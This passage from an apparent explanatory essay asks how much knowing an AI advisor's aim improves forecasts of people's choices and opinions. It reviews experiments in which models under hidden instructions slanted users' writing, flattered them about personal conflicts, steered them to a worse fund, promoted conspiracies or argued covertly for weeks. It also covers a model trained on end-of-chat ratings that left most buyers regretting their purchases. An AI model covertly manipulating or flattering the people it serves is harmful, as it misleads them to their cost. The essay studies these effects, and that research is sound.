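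Needing information about the advisor also doesn't mean needing to treat the pair as one agent. Suppose an observer models the pair as one agent that wants accurate forecasts. This one-agent model predicts the announcement of 95% as well as the two-agent model does. But if the landlord then doubles the rent, the one-agent model predicts that the manager will go ahead with the second shop to make the forecast come true. The two-agent model predicts that she will reconsider, because she never cared whether the forecast was accurate.

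## Experiments that change the advisor's aim and keep the people the same

Researchers can't rerun the manager's year with a different AI model to see whether she would still have opened the second shop, but they can approximate that test by randomly assigning many people to advisors with different aims and comparing what the groups do. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in what they believe and want, so an observer who knows only the people has to make the same forecast for every group. If the groups' behaviour then differs by more than chance would produce, that forecast is wrong for at least one group.

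The size of the difference shows how much the aim is worth knowing. Suppose two aims are equally likely, and people do something at rate *p*₁ under one and *p*₂ under the other. Without knowing the aim, the best forecast is the average of the two rates. Learning the aim improves the average logarithmic score by

H((*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2) − [H(*p*₁) + H(*p*₂)]/2 nats,

where H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). Many studies measure opinions on a scale instead. If the answers in both groups form bell curves of the same width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart, the gain is about *d*²/8 as long as *d* is small. Half the shift therefore brings only a quarter of the gain.

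In most of these experiments, the researchers set the advisor's aim by giving the model hidden instructions about which side to take. A developer who trains a model towards an objective has less direct control, and the model may learn something else. Experiments with instructed advisors can show how people respond to an advisor with a known aim, but not how reliably training produces such an advisor.

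### Writing with a slanted assistant

An early example is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from OpenAI's GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The researchers had also tried to give the model an opinion by further training, but the trained versions didn't express it consistently.

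The instructions predicted the suggestions well. Independent judges rated 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions as supporting the intended side and 8% as balanced. If these figures hold for both aims, knowing the aim improves a forecast of a suggested sentence's position by at least 0.42 nats, out of a possible 0.69.

The people were harder to predict. Those with the supportive assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the supportive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On the full answer scale, the two assistants moved opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations in opposite directions. Knowing which assistant someone had used would therefore improve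 a forecast of their survey answer by about 0.02 nats, a twentieth of the gain in forecasting a single suggested sentence.

Some of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, described in Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with an assistant that favoured the tests. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the opinions of people who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than the opinions of people who wrote without help. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

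Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. So an observer who records what the advice said but not how it was delivered will misjudge its effect. The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. It measured people's opinions weeks in advance. The opinions of those who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group's didn't change.

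### Flattery and apologies

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used hidden instructions to make one version of the model treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the other version. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, was 0.49 points lower.

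The published confidence intervals imply that these shifts are roughly 0.63 and 0.26 standard deviations. At those sizes, knowing the advisor's aim improves a forecast of how far someone feels in the right by about 0.05 nats, but improves a forecast of their willingness to make amends by only 0.008 nats. The smaller gain is on the measure closer to behaviour, and even that measure covers only intentions, since nobody checked who apologised.

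In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The shifts were 2.07 and 1.34 points, at least twice as large as when people discussed their own conflicts. An observer who saw only the imagined cases would greatly overestimate the advice's effect in real ones. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* (2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and again finds that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

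Neither version of GPT-4o was neutral, so the experiment with real conflicts compares the effects of two opposite slants, and we can't tell how much either one changed people's responses compared with having no advisor. But the flattering version resembles ordinary products. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven language models without such instructions and found that they affirmed people's actions about 50% more often than humans did. People also rated the flattering version's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Over months, an advisor's slant could change how often people ask for advice as well as what they do with it.

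### Choosing a product

Two experiments more closely resemble the shop. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30.

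The share of people choosing a given fund therefore differs by about 50 percentage points between the two aims. If between half and three quarters of people choose the better fund unaided, knowing the aim improves prediction by 0.13–0.17 nats. An observer who predicts that everyone will choose the promoted fund will be right about 75% of the time, while one who doesn't know the aim can be right only 50–70% of the time. The human-only model would be especially poor at predicting choices of the worse fund, because no ordinary financial goal gives anyone a reason to buy it.

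The other experiment varied the training. Developers often train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to advise customers. They trained the first on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the second on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met their needs. A larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings.

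The researchers then recruited 200 real people and randomly assigned them to one version or the other. Each person needed a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and saw a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask the assistant about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. Afterwards they found out whether the product had the feature, and they could return it.

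| | Ratings at the end of the conversation | Ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The columns show which ratings the developers used in training. A choice has a value of −1 if the product lacks the feature, 0 if the person buys nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

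Both versions were trained to satisfy customers, so knowing only that would not improve an observer's forecast of regret. An observer who also knew when the ratings were collected could improve the forecast by about 0.09 nats. Seeing how happy customers were when they left would not have helped, because they were about equally happy with both versions. The experiment measures how training affects what real people do, so it is the most direct evidence here on whether a training objective helps to predict an operator. But it covers one small model and ten shopping scenarios, and the customers whose ratings shaped the training were simulated.

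Training can also make a model better at pursuing an aim that someone else sets. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, chatbots trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than those without such training.

### The same aim with different results

Models given the same aim differ in how much they persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

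A model may also refuse the aim it is given. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Several models substantially raised or lowered belief as instructed, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. An observer who used the instruction to promote a theory to predict GPT-5.2's answers would therefore have been wrong.

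The effect of an advisor's aim also depends on the people it advises. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an election study in which researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the chatbots moved candidate ratings by just over two points in the United States but about ten in Canada and Poland.

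Sometimes an advisor's aim has no visible effect. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. Conversations meant to weaken the views made people less confident, but conversations meant to strengthen them had no measurable effect. Knowing that the AI was trying to strengthen someone's views could have helped an observer predict much of the conversation, but not the person's confidence afterwards.

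The effect can also depend on whether people know the advisor's aim, as it did for the manager who discounted recommendations from a sales-trained model. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling them beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the chatbot's exact persuasive instructions before the conversation. Seeing the instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, whereas a label had little effect.

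However, warning people about the writing assistants' bias made no difference in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments. The fund-promoting chatbot was just as effective when people thought a bank had provided it and knew the bank had an interest in their choice. So an observer who knows that the operator has been told about the advisor's aim would still need to test how much that particular warning changes the operator's response.

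### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All these experiments showed people the advisor's case, whereas outside a laboratory people choose what to ask. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

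The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

By the *d*²/8 rule, knowing that someone's chatbot was arguing covertly would improve an observer's forecast of that person's opinion by about 0.0001 nats. Knowing about the open conversation would improve it by about 0.016 nats, over a hundred times as much. The data would typically have to cover about 21,000 people in the covert case, and 185 in the open one, to favour the better-informed observer by 20 to 1.

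The covert chatbot's aim may still have predicted its answers about the policy very well. But the aim doesn't determine whether the person raises the subject, and someone who mostly wants recipes gives the chatbot few chances to discuss it. We can't tell from the average shift whether the chatbot's arguments were weak or rare. The open conversation also came last, so its effect may have had less time to fade. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users to debate.

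Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the strong effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. Covert persuasion as weak as in the eight-week experiment would be nearly impossible to notice in ordinary life, so people could be attempting it without any visible cases. Still, the lack of visible cases suggests that knowing about an attempt would help an observer little. The shop manager's case is different because every morning she asks her model about the decision the observer wants to predict.

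### From the average to the individual

An advisor's aim can shift the average opinion without changing the best forecast for any one person. In the survey on social media, 45% of people who had used the supportive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Because both figures are below half, an observer making a yes-or-no forecast for each person should predict "no" in either group. If the groups are the same size, that forecast is right 60% of the time, whether or not the observer knows the assistant's aim.

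The table compares some of the effects, assuming the two conditions are equally likely. For answers on a scale, the forecast is whether a person's answer will be above or below the middle of all the answers.

| Forecast | Right without knowing the aim | Right knowing the aim | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of fund (Greubel and colleagues) | 50–70% | 75% | 0.13–0.17 |
| Regret (Liang and colleagues) | 57% | 71% | 0.09 |
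| Feeling in the right (Cheng and colleagues) | 50% | 62% | 0.05 |
| View of social media, opposite slants (Jakesch and colleagues) | 50% | 58% | 0.02 |
| Policy view, open argument (Velez and colleagues) | 50% | 57% | 0.016 |
| Willingness to make amends (Cheng and colleagues) | 50% | 55% | 0.008 |
| Policy view, hidden argument (Velez and colleagues) | 50% | 51% | 0.0001 |

Knowing the advisor's aim is most useful for predicting choices that people make right after getting advice about them. For general opinions, even with the stronger effects, an observer who knows the aim still makes more than half as many errors as a coin toss would.

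An average also doesn't show how many people changed. If the share saying yes rises from 35% to 45%, the advisor may have changed the answers of just 10% of people, or as many as 80% if all of the 35% switched to no and another 45% switched to yes. Researchers can't tell which happened, because they never see the same person's answer both with and without the advisor. Likewise, the eight-week shift of 1 point doesn't prove that nearly everyone kept the same answer.

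Two aims with similar average effects can also affect individuals differently. Costello and colleagues found no consistent difference in how far their models could raise and lower belief in conspiracies, but arguing against a theory produced more large changes in individuals. Suppose one advisor moves everyone by 10 points and another moves one person in five by 50. The averages are equal, but someone who is 30 points from changing sides would change only with the second advisor, and only if she is one of the people it moves. An observer predicting her behaviour has to work out whether she is.

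Predicting how someone will respond to the advisor takes information about that person. About one in four of Jakesch's participants accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post. People accepted more when they probably already agreed with the model, and those who wrote quickly moved further towards its side.

Knowing the person can also make the aim more informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that people's opinions before and after the eight weeks have a correlation of 0.8. Knowing the earlier opinion improves the forecast by 0.51 nats, far more than the aim can add. But it also removes much of the variation that hides the advisor's effect. If the open conversation moves everyone by the same amount, knowing about it improves the forecast by 0.045 nats once the earlier opinion is known, instead of 0.016. The observer does best by modelling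 both the person and the advisor, as the two-agent model does.

### While advised and afterwards

The manager may put the cheap lamp in the window because the recommendation is on her screen, and go back to solid lamps as soon as she stops asking for advice. An observer needs to know the recommendation's immediate effect to predict tomorrow's display, and how much of that effect lasts to predict what she will do after cancelling the subscription.

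In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, each assistant shifted the opinions in people's writing by about half a standard deviation while they had its help. In the survey after the task, the shift was about 0.2 standard deviations. By the *d*²/8 rule, knowing whether someone had a slanted assistant gives about 0.03 nats of information about the opinions in their writing, but only 0.005 about their survey answers.

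*Warning people about the risk of AI error* separates the two stages in a task where people classify tissue samples. Participants first classified samples with recommendations from an AI that made systematic mistakes on one kind of sample, then classified more samples without it. The researchers expected people to keep repeating the AI's mistakes in the second stage, as they had in earlier work by Vicente and Matute. When that happens, even an observer who sees that no advice is on the screen can predict people's answers better by knowing what the AI recommended before.

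Changes in opinion can also outlast the conversation. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, the loss of confidence lasted up to 21 days. But later corrections reversed the effect of the models that promoted conspiracies, so a forecast of someone's beliefs next month also depends on what they hear in between.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts, a rare test of whether people adopt an advisor's aim in what they do themselves. Arguments against a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts. Arguments for one made people believe it more but had little effect on their posts. An observer who treated each of these participants and the advisor as one agent with the goal of spreading the theory would have expected the posts to spread it too. A model of someone who had heard a convincing case but had her own standards for what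 to share would have fitted the posts better.
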